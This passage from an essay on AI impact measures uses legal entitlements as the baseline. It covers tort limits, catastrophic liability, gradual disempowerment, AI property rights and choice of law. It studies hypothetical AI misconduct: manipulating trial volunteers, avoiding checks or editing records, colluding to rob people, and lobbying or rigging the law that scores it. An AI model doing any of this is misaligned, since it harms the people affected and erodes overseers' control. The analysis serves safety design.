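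$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\; E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much someone who already knows the creature's present inner state, action and perceptions can learn from the environment about the creature's next inner state and action. $\text{Agg}$ is an average or a maximum over time.

If Ben reads a notice, the news reaches him through his eyes, so there is no infiltration. If a robot tosses a coin and, when it lands heads, injects him with a sedative before he can notice anything, the coin determines whether he falls asleep, and the infiltration is 1 bit. But if the robot injects him at noon every day, an observer could predict the injection, so the measured infiltration is zero. The result depends on which possible histories the designer includes, so a usable version of the measure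 would have to compare what happens if the robot injects him with what happens if it does not.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and has led a British government programme on AI safety, uses such a comparison in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. He starts with a simplified model of a person in which the world affects them only through normal channels. An action pierces the person's boundary if it makes the model's predictions worse than they would otherwise be. Entombing someone's house in concrete would probably pierce the boundary, because people can normally walk out into the street, but destroying all of their food sources would "almost surely not". He concludes that an AI also needs a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere.

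Dalrymple had already added a minimum of this kind in a 2022 proposal, which *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes. It describes an AI that guarantees basic security and judges its success by the worst-off citizen. With $v_i$ for the violations of citizen $i$'s boundaries, $r_i$ for their access to natural resources and $r^*$ for the guaranteed minimum, one way to write its goal is

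$$U = \min_i \big[-v_i - \max(0,\; r^* - r_i)\big]$$

If each of 100 people by the bay is guaranteed 0.4 tonnes of fish, emptying the bay lowers $U$ from 0 to −0.4 regardless of who owns the fish, so $U$ captures the loss that the entitlement baseline misses. But $U$ also falls to −0.4 if 99 people eat and one gets nothing, so after failing one person completely, the AI has no reason to feed the rest. Adding up the shortfalls would correct this. The goal is also meant for a guardian responsible for everyone's security, so the designer of a fishing AI would have to separate the shortfalls it caused from those caused by other boats.

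In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple agrees that plants and animals should have protected boundaries to some degree. That would give some weight to the fox, but also to every fish in the bay, so an AI could not catch even one fish without a violation. The proposal has no scale for comparing a fish with a person's need for food. It also doesn't account for consent. Dalrymple notes that without further rules, an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour with the patient's consent. He hopes that Critch's idea of boundary protocols, which are rules for opening a boundary willingly, will deal with this, but said he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

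A commenter on the same discussion suggested building systems around boundaries that the law already protects, because property and political borders vary too much between cultures for anyone to derive them from physics. That would restore consent and make disputes easier to settle. The designer would still have to add the guaranteed minimum of natural resources separately and set its level for each person and resource.

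## Harms that the law allows or cannot price

The fish in the remote bay had no owner, but other losses fall on people who do have legal rights, and the law still gives them no remedy. Sometimes the law does not protect the interest they lost, such as a shopkeeper's interest in keeping customers. In other cases they have a right but cannot enforce it, because the damage is spread too thinly, appears too late, is too hard to prove or is too large for anyone to pay. An entitlement baseline leaves out interests the law does not protect, but it can still include rights that people cannot enforce, because a designer can use tort law's list of rights without requiring that the victim could afford to sue or that the defendant could pay.

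### Smoke and prices

Externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on outsiders, can act physically or through prices. Suppose Ben's café sells 100 coffees a day at $4 each, and each costs $2 to make. Ann's AI opens a café for her across the street. If smoke from her roaster ruins his tablecloths, the externality is physical, and nobody receives what Ben loses.

Now suppose there is no smoke, but Ann makes the same coffee at the same cost and sells it for $3. All of Ben's customers cross the road, and so do 20 people who would have paid at most $3.50.

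| Who | Change per day |
|---|---|
| Ben | −$200 |
| Ann | +$120 |
| Ben's former customers | +$100 |
| New customers | +$10 |
| Total | +$30 |

An AI that lost points for Ben's $200 would end up 80 points behind, so it would never open the café, even though opening it would leave the people on the street $30 better off in total. It also could not outbid anyone at an auction or tell Ann that another supplier is cheaper.

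The law usually gives Ben nothing for his lost customers. Lawyers call this *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal injury. The entitlement formula counts the loss as zero because Ben has no right to anyone's business. An inaction baseline would count it as a change the AI caused, so a designer who wanted the AI to trade would have to write an exception for such losses. The legal measure already contains that exception, which is one of the better reasons to use it.

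English courts once extended this tolerance to cartels. In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor* (1892), an association of shipowners, formed to raise its members' profits, cut its rates to keep a rival out of the China tea trade. The House of Lords held that the rival had no claim. Modern competition law would forbid such a cartel, so an AI that learned only the old tort rule would treat it as harmless.

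Price effects can also be very large. The market research firm IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). This implies an average of about $455 in 2025. The main cause is demand from AI data centres, since supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Part of the rise in the average therefore comes from there being fewer cheap phones, though IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10% to 30%.

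Nobody has a legal right to last year's price, so the entitlement baseline scores all of this as zero. The effect also comes from the industry as a whole. An agent that orders memory for one server moves the price too little for anyone to detect, so even a measure that counted price effects would attribute almost nothing to it. Memory makers receive some of what phone buyers lose, as Ann received some of what Ben lost. But a dollar total doesn't show who bears the losses, and a person who can no longer afford any phone may lose more than a chip company gains.

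### Lost profits and lies

The law's boundary does not follow the economists' distinction exactly. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, a contractor carelessly dug through a power cable and cut off a nearby steel factory's electricity for 15 hours. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for metal that the factory would have melted if the power had stayed on. That was a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from damage to the claimant's body or property. If an AI had been driving the digger, an entitlement baseline that followed the court would have counted only £768 of the £2,535 loss against it.

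Judges refuse these claims largely because they fear unlimited liability. One severed cable can stop work at hundreds of businesses, and a contractor could hardly insure against all their lost profits. This concern is weaker for an impact measure, because a penalty in a reward function doesn't bankrupt anyone. A designer could penalize the AI for the full 2,535 when it digs carelessly. The penalty should depend on carelessness, because otherwise an AI might refuse to dig near a city's main cable even after checking the maps.

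Unlike undercutting a rival, deceiving customers is a tort when a person does it. AI developers generally have no duty in negligence to prevent purely economic losses, but Ramakrishnan argues that courts should create one for models that behave like fraudsters. He cites a case in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely economic, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. Even before courts settle the developer's duty, the designer of an impact measure can list the right not to be defrauded among the entitlements and penalize the AI for violating it.

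### Rights that people cannot enforce

Suppose an AI runs a power plant whose soot costs each of 5 million people $2 a year in extra cleaning, or $10 million in total. A filter would cost $1 million. Nobody sues over $2, but a class action, in which one lawsuit represents many people, spreads the cost of suing. Even then, a court may find that a little soot interferes too little with anyone's property to count as a tort.

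If the designer copies that threshold, the crossing term is zero for each person, and the AI gets a score of zero for causing $10 million of damage. If the designer drops the threshold and gives each person's exposure a weight of 2, the AI loses 10 million points and installs the filter. Dropping every threshold would go too far, because the AI would owe something for each cooking smell and footstep. Courts developed these limits for single sources of harm, such as one chimney, whereas a popular AI model runs in many copies at once. If each of a million copies costs a stranger $1, a court that looks at any one copy will find the loss too small to act on. A designer could instead apply the threshold to the total loss across everyone affected and every copy of the model.

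A different problem is that a harm with many contributors may have no single but-for cause. Suppose that the fish in a lake belong to a club and are worth 1,000, and that they die if the lake receives more than 100 units of waste a year. Ten AI-run factories release 15 units each. If one of them released nothing, the other nine would still release 135, so no factory is a but-for cause of the deaths. Each AI also scores zero against the inaction baseline.

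Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof in such cases. Many companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later, and the daughters often could not show whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Ramakrishnan considers asbestos a more important example in practice, because courts there radically changed what victims had to prove.

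A designer could similarly divide the loss of the fish in proportion to each factory's waste. At first, each AI loses 100 points. An AI that cuts its factory's waste to 5 units is then responsible for 5 of the remaining 140 units and loses about 36 points, even though that cut alone does not save the fish. If the expense of cutting lowers an AI's score by less than 64 points, the AIs have a reason to keep cutting until total waste falls to 100 units and the fish survive. This method requires someone to measure all ten factories' waste.

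The DES cases also show that harm can take a long time to appear. By the time it does, the companies responsible may have closed and the time limit for suing may have passed. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness because it usually discounts future rewards. At a discount of 10% a year, a loss of 1,000 points in thirty years counts for only about 42 today. If someone can predict the loss, the designer can correct this by subtracting the full amount from the AI's reward when it acts.

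Ramakrishnan concludes that the legal requirement to prove causation gives developers a reason to make the riskier choice of publishing their models for anyone to download. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it, but one that publishes the model cannot. If a criminal uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will have more trouble proving which model it was. The requirement also discourages developers from studying the harm their products do, because a record of known dangers helps the people who sue them.

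An AI has the same incentive if its penalty depends on what it knew or on what its overseers can trace. In the copyright experiment described earlier, the agents often hadn't opened the notice that showed who owned a photograph. A designer can reduce this incentive by penalising an AI for failing to check when checking is easy, and by keeping the records where the AI can't edit them.

### Losses that nobody could pay

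Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and rules before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Ability to pay is a serious problem for advanced AI because some possible accidents would cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

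Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among increasingly expensive safety regimes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected damage | Cost plus expected payment by the developer |
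|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a developer that has to pay for any catastrophe, however careful it was, does best under the basic one because it can never lose more than its $5 billion.

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes two changes to tort law. He compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things face strict liability, so they must pay for the resulting harm even if they took reasonable care. Weil prefers strict liability to negligence because courts in negligence cases tend to ask narrow questions about care. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth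 the risk or the driver needed such a large car.

His other proposal deals with harm too large to pay for. He imagines an AI that cannot find enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Weil treats this as a near miss, since a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. He wants the company to pay punitive damages for that larger risk as well as compensation for the injuries. If a court can collect at most $M$ from a company, and $k$ near misses occur for each catastrophe, these damages can cover a catastrophe that costs up to

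$$H = k \times M$$

With $M$ at $5 billion and 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, they cover $5 trillion. With only 10 near misses, they cover $50 billion, which is too little for the example above. Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts that his approach depends on near misses being common, and that nobody could sue over AI interference in an election or over a developer's published model that led a rival to release one carelessly.

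Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about negligence. He says courts can already find it negligent to release a product at all, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also thinks strict liability gives worse incentives when a company might go bankrupt, because it takes everything from careful and careless companies alike, whereas a careful company may keep its assets under negligence. If a court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer in the table would spend $50 million and expect to pay no damages, so it would do better than under the basic regime, which costs it $60 million.

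Learned Hand's formula, however, requires the comprehensive regime, because the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected damage. If courts required that regime, the developer would still do better to be negligent, at an expected cost of $60 million, than to spend $200 million on complying. No rule that takes only the developer's assets could make the comprehensive regime worthwhile for the developer, since it expects to lose just $100 million if it takes no precautions.

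Ramakrishnan himself concludes that tort law is inadequate for frontier AI and in some ways makes matters worse, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it. He would like legislatures to consider extra damages for companies that fail to investigate harm, and personal liability for directors in some cases, but he doubts that this would be enough. He wants laws that require developers to study and reduce risks in advance, with independent parties checking their work. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but he changed his mind as dangerous capabilities emerged. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect no single answer and would use different liability rules for different applications and harms.

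A designer can penalize an AI 200 billion points for a $200 billion disaster, even if no court could collect the money. But designers often limit rewards and penalties to keep training stable, and an AI that has reached the limit receives no further penalty for causing more damage. An AI also cannot learn from a penalty for a disaster that never happens in training. Weil's idea helps here because near misses can occur in training, and the designer can set their penalties to reflect the larger risk.

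### Power gained through lawful purchases

Suppose Ann's AI invests her money well and buys a power station, a shipping line and a newspaper. Every seller agrees to the price, so the AI crosses no entitlement without consent, and its impact under the entitlement measure is zero. Attainable utility preservation, by contrast, penalises an AI for changes in how well it could pursue other goals. If the purchases double what the AI could achieve for each of those goals, the penalty fraction is 1 and the AI loses λ points. This works only if the AI controls what it buys. If it hands everything over to Ann, its own options may hardly change, so the penalty may be small even though she now owns all three.

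People could also lose power even if no AI is trying to gain it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that do not. Workers will then earn and spend less, and will have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear. A state that relies on taxes on AI profits will also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

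Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose that 100 plots of farmland are for rent. People and AI-run firms each have $100 to spend, so each plot rents for $2 and people get 50. If the firms' budget rises to $900 while people's stays the same, the rent rises to $10 and people get 10 plots. Because every lease is voluntary, a measure based on legal entitlements assigns every AI involved an impact of zero.

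This is the same kind of price effect as in the café example, where it was right to ignore it. A right to outbid others is harmless when a rival loses a few customers, but not when most people lose access to farmland. No single lease makes the effect harmful, so a measure applied to one action at a time has no point at which to start counting the harm.

The scenario is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. Governments could also tax AI profits and give people the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution or ownership of capital could keep people prosperous, but expect people's influence over economic decisions to decline anyway.

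### Whether respect for property would be enough

The economist Robin Hanson takes almost the opposite view. In 2009 he argued that people worry too much about whether future robots will share their values. He compared the question to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs neighbours who obey the law and do not steal. If robots far more capable than people respected property, and relied on the same laws among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world. On this view, the entitlement baseline measures what matters most, and leaving out lawful power is not a serious flaw.

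Growth strengthens the argument. If people owned just 1% of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, their share would be ten times the size of today's whole economy. The obvious objection is that robots with so much power would have no reason to leave people even that.

The researcher Katja Grace shared this doubt at first. An AI seems to gain by stealing when the value of the property, minus the cost of taking it, exceeds the value of what the owner would produce with it. For example, if a field is worth 100 to an AI and costs 10 to seize, and its owner would grow food worth 30 there, the AI is better off taking the field. But Grace noticed that this reasoning involves only one AI and one person. In a large group, law works as a promise by everyone to side with whoever is being robbed. An AI that wants to rob people must secretly recruit a majority, and anyone it approaches may report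 it. Those who join must also worry that the next majority will rob them.

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong that worry could be. Suppose each AI owns property worth 100 and would gain 5 from joining a theft of everything people own. Joining pays only if it raises the AI's chance of later losing everything in the same way by less than about 5 percentage points. The theft becomes less tempting as people become poorer relative to the AIs. If each AI's share of people's property were worth only 0.1, a rise of about 0.1 percentage points would be enough to make joining unprofitable.

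The calculation changes if AIs can rob people without putting one another at risk. Grace pointed out that a clear dividing line between humans and machines makes this easier, because everyone can see where the theft will stop. She therefore thought people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one law, than under separate rules for humans and machines. She also noted that compassion and conformity help keep human societies law-abiding, and AIs may have less of either.

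Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs should own property, because the fear of being next would then give them a reason to preserve the legal system. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) discussed with him a case that seems to count against this, the British settlement of Tasmania. The settlers took the island from its Aboriginal people and killed many of them, yet continued to respect property among themselves, drawing the kind of line that Grace warned about.

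Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. They argue that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Trade would give both sides something to lose from conflict. But the same rights would let AIs build up their own wealth, which could speed up the lawful loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

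Hanson's argument therefore works much better against fears of theft than against fears of being outbid. The comfortable retirement he describes requires savings. In the farmland example, landowners grow rich on the higher rent, while tenants go without. Many people's most valuable asset is their ability to work, and property law does not protect its price. If wages fell to almost nothing, AIs could respect all of these people's entitlements and still leave them with almost no income.

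### Adding other laws or a penalty on power

One way to cover these harms is to add regulatory and competition law to the list of entitlements. An emissions limit would make the power plant's soot a violation even if nobody sued, and a ban on cartels would apply to the shipowners. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI that repeatedly enters a company's database and destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand and stop the intrusion. Tort law offers no remedy, although a federal law on computer misuse might apply. The designer could list the state as the holder of the entitlement that each prohibition creates, as with the protection of endangered animals.

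This repair works best where regulators have already written a good rule. Shavell's considerations conflict for frontier AI. Developers could not pay for the worst harm, which favours rules made in advance, but they know more about the risks than regulators do, which favours liability. Competition law is also limited, because it forbids some ways of gaining a dominant position but generally allows a company to grow by offering something better. Ann's AI could therefore keep buying without breaking competition law.

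The other repair is to keep the legal measure and subtract a separate penalty for power. No published version combines the two, but a simple one would be

$$R(a) - I(a) - \mu \max(0,\; K(a) - K_0)$$

Here $R(a)$ is the task reward, $I(a)$ measures how much the action crosses entitlements, and $K(a)$ is the share of an important resource, such as a region's electricity, that the AI's side would control after the action. $K_0$ is the largest share that carries no penalty, and $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty for exceeding it. Ann's café has a share far below any sensible $K_0$, so her AI can still compete with Ben. If $K$ includes the holdings of Ann and of any system the AI has built, the AI cannot escape the penalty by handing the power station to one of them.

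The designer must then decide which resources matter and how much is too much, and property law doesn't settle either question. People can also control a resource without owning it, for instance through loans or long contracts. And the penalty still applies to each AI separately. If the allowance is 1% of the electricity supply and a million unrelated agents each control 0.00005%, they control half the supply between them and none is penalized.

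A regulator could lower the allowance as the agents' combined share rose, much as it would cut a fishing quota when fish stocks fell. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such limits would last. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have more and more money to spend on changing public opinion and the rules.

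## Laws that conflict, change or are unjust

Quotas and property rights usually apply within one country, while a software agent can act in several countries within a minute. The formula for impact requires one list of rights with one set of weights. Countries disagree about both, and each keeps revising its own list.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a start-up whose research agent scrapes websites, meaning that it copies their pages automatically, while nobody checks whether the sites allow it. Suppose that Ann sells tools and sends such an agent to collect 1,000 public profiles of carpenters, each worth 3 points to her. Ann lives in one country, the website's server is in another, and the carpenters live in a third. The three countries have different (invented) laws:

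- In Ann's country, anyone may copy a public page.
- In the server's country, a website's owner may forbid automated copying and claim 2 points for each page copied. This owner forbids it.
- In the carpenters' country, anyone whose personal information is collected without their agreement may claim 5 points. Of the 1,000 carpenters, 100 have agreed.

The agent copies a profile only if the 3 points exceed the penalty for that profile. The strictest rule counts every right that any of the three laws recognises.

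| Whose law applies | Impact of copying all 1,000 profiles | Profiles the agent copies | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's country | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The server's country | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The carpenters' country | 4,500 | 100 | 300 |
| The strictest of all | 6,500 | 100 | 100 |

If the law of Ann's country applies, the carpenters lose their protection because of a law they had no vote on. Users elsewhere could also evade their own laws by running the agent through an account in Ann's country.

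The server's location has little to do with anyone's interests. The website's owner can move the pages abroad overnight or keep copies in several countries, and the carpenters wouldn't know that their rights had changed.

The law of the country where the carpenters live protects them but not the website's owner. It is also awkward to apply, because the agent has to find out where each carpenter lives and may have to collect personal information before it knows whether that is allowed.

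The strictest rule protects everybody in this example, but it also lets any one country restrict what people do in all the others. Suppose the server's country also lets politicians forbid the copying of pages that criticise them, with each copied page counting for 50 points. If 40 of the carpenters are town councillors who object to such pages, the impact rises from 6,500 to 8,500, although their own country gives them no such right. The rule also fails when laws impose opposite duties. If Ann's country required her to keep customer records for five years and the carpenters' country let customers demand deletion, she would break one of the two laws.

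Regulators dealt with a similar case involving Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from billions of photographs it copied from the web. In 2022, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, although it argued that European law did not apply to a company with no offices or customers there. In effect, the authorities applied the law of the place where the people in the photographs were. But in 2019 the European Union's highest court limited the reach of EU privacy law, holding that it did not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide.

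### How courts choose a law

Courts use a body of rules called conflict of laws in cross-border disputes to decide whether they may hear a case, which country's law to apply, and when to enforce a foreign judgment. The second question, choice of law, is the important one for an impact measure. Courts usually answer it separately for each kind of claim, based on a fact that connects the claim to a country.

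American courts once chose which law to apply mainly by where the injury happened. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a New York couple took a friend on a trip to Ontario and crashed the car there. Ontario law barred a guest from suing the driver, while New York law did not. New York's highest court applied New York law because everyone involved lived in New York and the crash happened in Ontario largely by chance. Many states now ask which place has the most significant relationship to the dispute, a flexible test whose results are hard to predict.

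European rules are more fixed. Under the Rome II regulation, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the act took place elsewhere. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. For copyright, courts use the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. The regulation excludes privacy claims, which the carpenters would make, so national rules govern those.

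No published source adapts the impact formula to several countries, but the legal method suggests how. Let $L(e)$ be the law that governs entitlement $e$. The superscripts below show which law supplies each term:

$$I(a) = \sum_{e \in E} w_e^{L(e)}\; x_e^{L(e)}(a)\,\big(1 - c_e^{L(e)}(a)\big)$$

In Ann's case, the law of the server's country would probably govern the website owner's claim, if the owner's business is there, and the law of the carpenters' country would govern the carpenters' claims. Copying all the profiles then has an impact of 6,500, the same as under the strictest rule. But the councillors' objections add nothing to the impact, because their own law determines what they can claim. This method also makes evasion harder, because an agent can switch servers in seconds without changing which law governs the 1,000 carpenters' claims.

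Kolt and colleagues also start from established principles of conflict of laws. They list facts that could connect an AI to a jurisdiction, including where it operates and the locations of its servers, developer, deployer, user and the people it affects. They leave open which of these facts should determine the applicable law, and whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. An AI could work out which law applies from location data, information about its user, and contracts that name a governing law. Developers could also write rules about jurisdiction into its instructions.

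These methods mostly identify the law that applies to the user. Location data can show where Ann is, but not where the carpenters are, and a contract between Ann and a developer cannot waive the rights of people who never signed it. Kolt and colleagues recognise that the location of third parties complicates the choice of law, and they call for tests of how accurately AI systems make that choice.

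Some cross-border cases are easier. Suppose an agent run from the United States broke into an Australian government data portal. Both countries prohibit breaking into computers, so the choice between their laws would affect the size of the penalty more than whether there should be one.

### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

Even within one country, it can be unclear whose permission an AI needs. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. If Ann asks the assistant to buy a drill through her Amazon account, she has agreed to the purchase. But Amazon has told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar California law.

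In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. It found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. In the formula's terms, Amazon held the entitlement, so only its consent counted. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the hacking law to AI agents.

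On 4 August, a federal appeals court cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) based his reasoning on how the assistant works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judge concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

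The ruling is narrow. Judge Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a company with more control over its assistant would itself count as entering the store. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the appeals court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

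Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court about its servers. If Amazon is right, the facts behind the August ruling may change. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

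An entitlement baseline that followed these events would have scored the same drill purchase differently in March and in August. The contract claim is another difficulty, because a baseline made only of property and tort law leaves out Ann's promise to Amazon. A designer could add the promise, since an agent acting for Ann should not break her promises. Tort law may protect Amazon less than contract law does. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff had not trespassed on Intel's computers, because the emails did not damage the computers or slow them down.

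The weight would also be hard to set. Amazon's claimed losses included the hours its staff spent on tools to detect and block Comet, and Judge Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm to customers' goodwill weak. If a platform's main loss is what it spends on keeping agents out, assessed damages will be small, whereas a property rule would let the platform refuse agents for any reason.

A procedure by Cullen O'Keefe, which Boeglin reproduces, includes a legal adviser, human or AI, that could help an agent in such doubtful cases. The AI does nothing that is clearly illegal. If an act may be illegal, the AI gives the adviser all the relevant facts without bias, then weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to its user. This last step lets the AI violate a doubtful right if the gain is large enough. A simpler precaution is for an agent to identify itself, so that a platform can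 refuse it. The dispute began largely because Perplexity chose not to identify its agent, and Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself either. But a platform that can recognise every agent can also shut out competitors, and Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

American courts have not settled whether developers may train AI on copyrighted text. The Rio Times summarised the rulings in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025, two Californian judges ruled that training was fair use in the cases before them, though one said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

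The location of the copying can decide a copyright case before anyone discusses whether the copying was fair. The picture library Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Developers can choose where to train a model, so they have some control over which country's copyright law applies.

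### Freezing the law or following it

An old legal maxim gave landowners everything above their land, up to the heavens. Air travel made that impractical. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military planes flew 83 feet above a chicken farm in North Carolina, and so many frightened birds died that the farm had to close. The US Supreme Court said the maxim had "no place in the modern world", but still required the government to compensate the Causbys, because such low and frequent flights had taken part of their property. Congress had already opened the air above a certain height, generally 500 feet outside towns, to everyone. Rights below that height remained vague.

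That vagueness mattered little before delivery drones. The law professor Troy Rule argued in *Airspace in an Age of Drones* (2015) that landowners should have a clear right to exclude drones from the air above their land, up to roughly the height where the public airspace begins.

Suppose Ann's drone makes a delivery worth 20 points and crosses 50 gardens at 200 feet, and each trespass has a weight of 1. Under the old maxim, the flight has an impact of 50, so the drone stays on the ground. Under *Causby*, the impact is zero if the drone doesn't interfere with anyone's use of their garden. Under Rule's proposal, the impact is 50 unless the owners agree.

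A designer could fix the baseline to the law as it stood at the date of training. The AI would then be predictable, and nobody could weaken its penalties by changing a statute. But its assumptions about who owns what would increasingly differ from those of the people around it. If the baseline instead changes with the law, it reflects what people can currently claim, but repealing a law can immediately remove a protection.

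Courts can also change the legal status of things that have already happened. In *Mabo v. Queensland* (1992), Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody when the British arrived, and recognised that the Meriam people of the Murray Islands had held rights to their land all along. If an AI had cleared that land in 1991, a measurement based on the law as most lawyers then understood it would have found little or no impact on the Meriam people. For training, it makes sense to use the law that the AI could have known when it acted, but a record of its effects on people should be corrected after the ruling.

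An AI scored by current law may also have a reason to influence that law. Under Rule's proposal, Ann's drone earns nothing, because each flight would lose more points than it gained. If the law opened the air above the gardens, 1,000 flights a year would earn 20,000 points. A lobbying campaign that raised the chance of this change by 10 percentage points would therefore add an expected 2,000 points a year. Since lobbying infringes nobody's property rights, it counts as having no impact under the entitlement baseline.

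AI systems could help shape the rules that govern them. Kolt describes them drafting legislation, interpreting contracts and writing judicial opinions, and expects them to bring lawsuits as well. The law professor Marc Galanter explained in 1974 how anyone who goes to court often can shape the rules without winning every case. An insurer, for instance, can settle the cases that might set a precedent bad for it and fight only those likely to set a good one. A million copies of an AI that share the same interest could do this far more systematically.

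Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues studied a general version of this problem in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). An agent that learns its goal while acting may steer the learning towards an easy goal. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's choices cannot change, on average, which goal it ends up with. In the legal case, the AI should be free to investigate what the law is but should gain nothing by changing it.

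One way to do this is to score the AI by the law as it would have been if the AI had stayed out of politics and the courts. This brings back the inaction baseline, and nobody can reliably say what a legislature would otherwise have done. A more practical method is to fix the version of the law used for scoring at the start of each task and have people update it between tasks. An AI that cares only about delivering today's parcel then gains nothing from changing next year's statute. The method works poorly for long tasks, such as running a delivery fleet for ten years. It also doesn't stop Ann, or the company that built the drone, from lobbying.

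### Rights as political choices

Freezing the legal reference point would preserve a particular distribution of wealth and power, and updating it as the law changes would accept whatever distribution comes next. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that no such distribution is neutral. In his account, owners can coerce a worker into a factory job without ordering him to take it. He has to eat, and the state will use force to stop him from taking food that belongs to others, so he needs money and has to accept terms from somebody who has it. Workers also coerce owners by withholding their labour. Hale thought the bargain they reach depends on how much power the law gives each side to withhold what the other needs.

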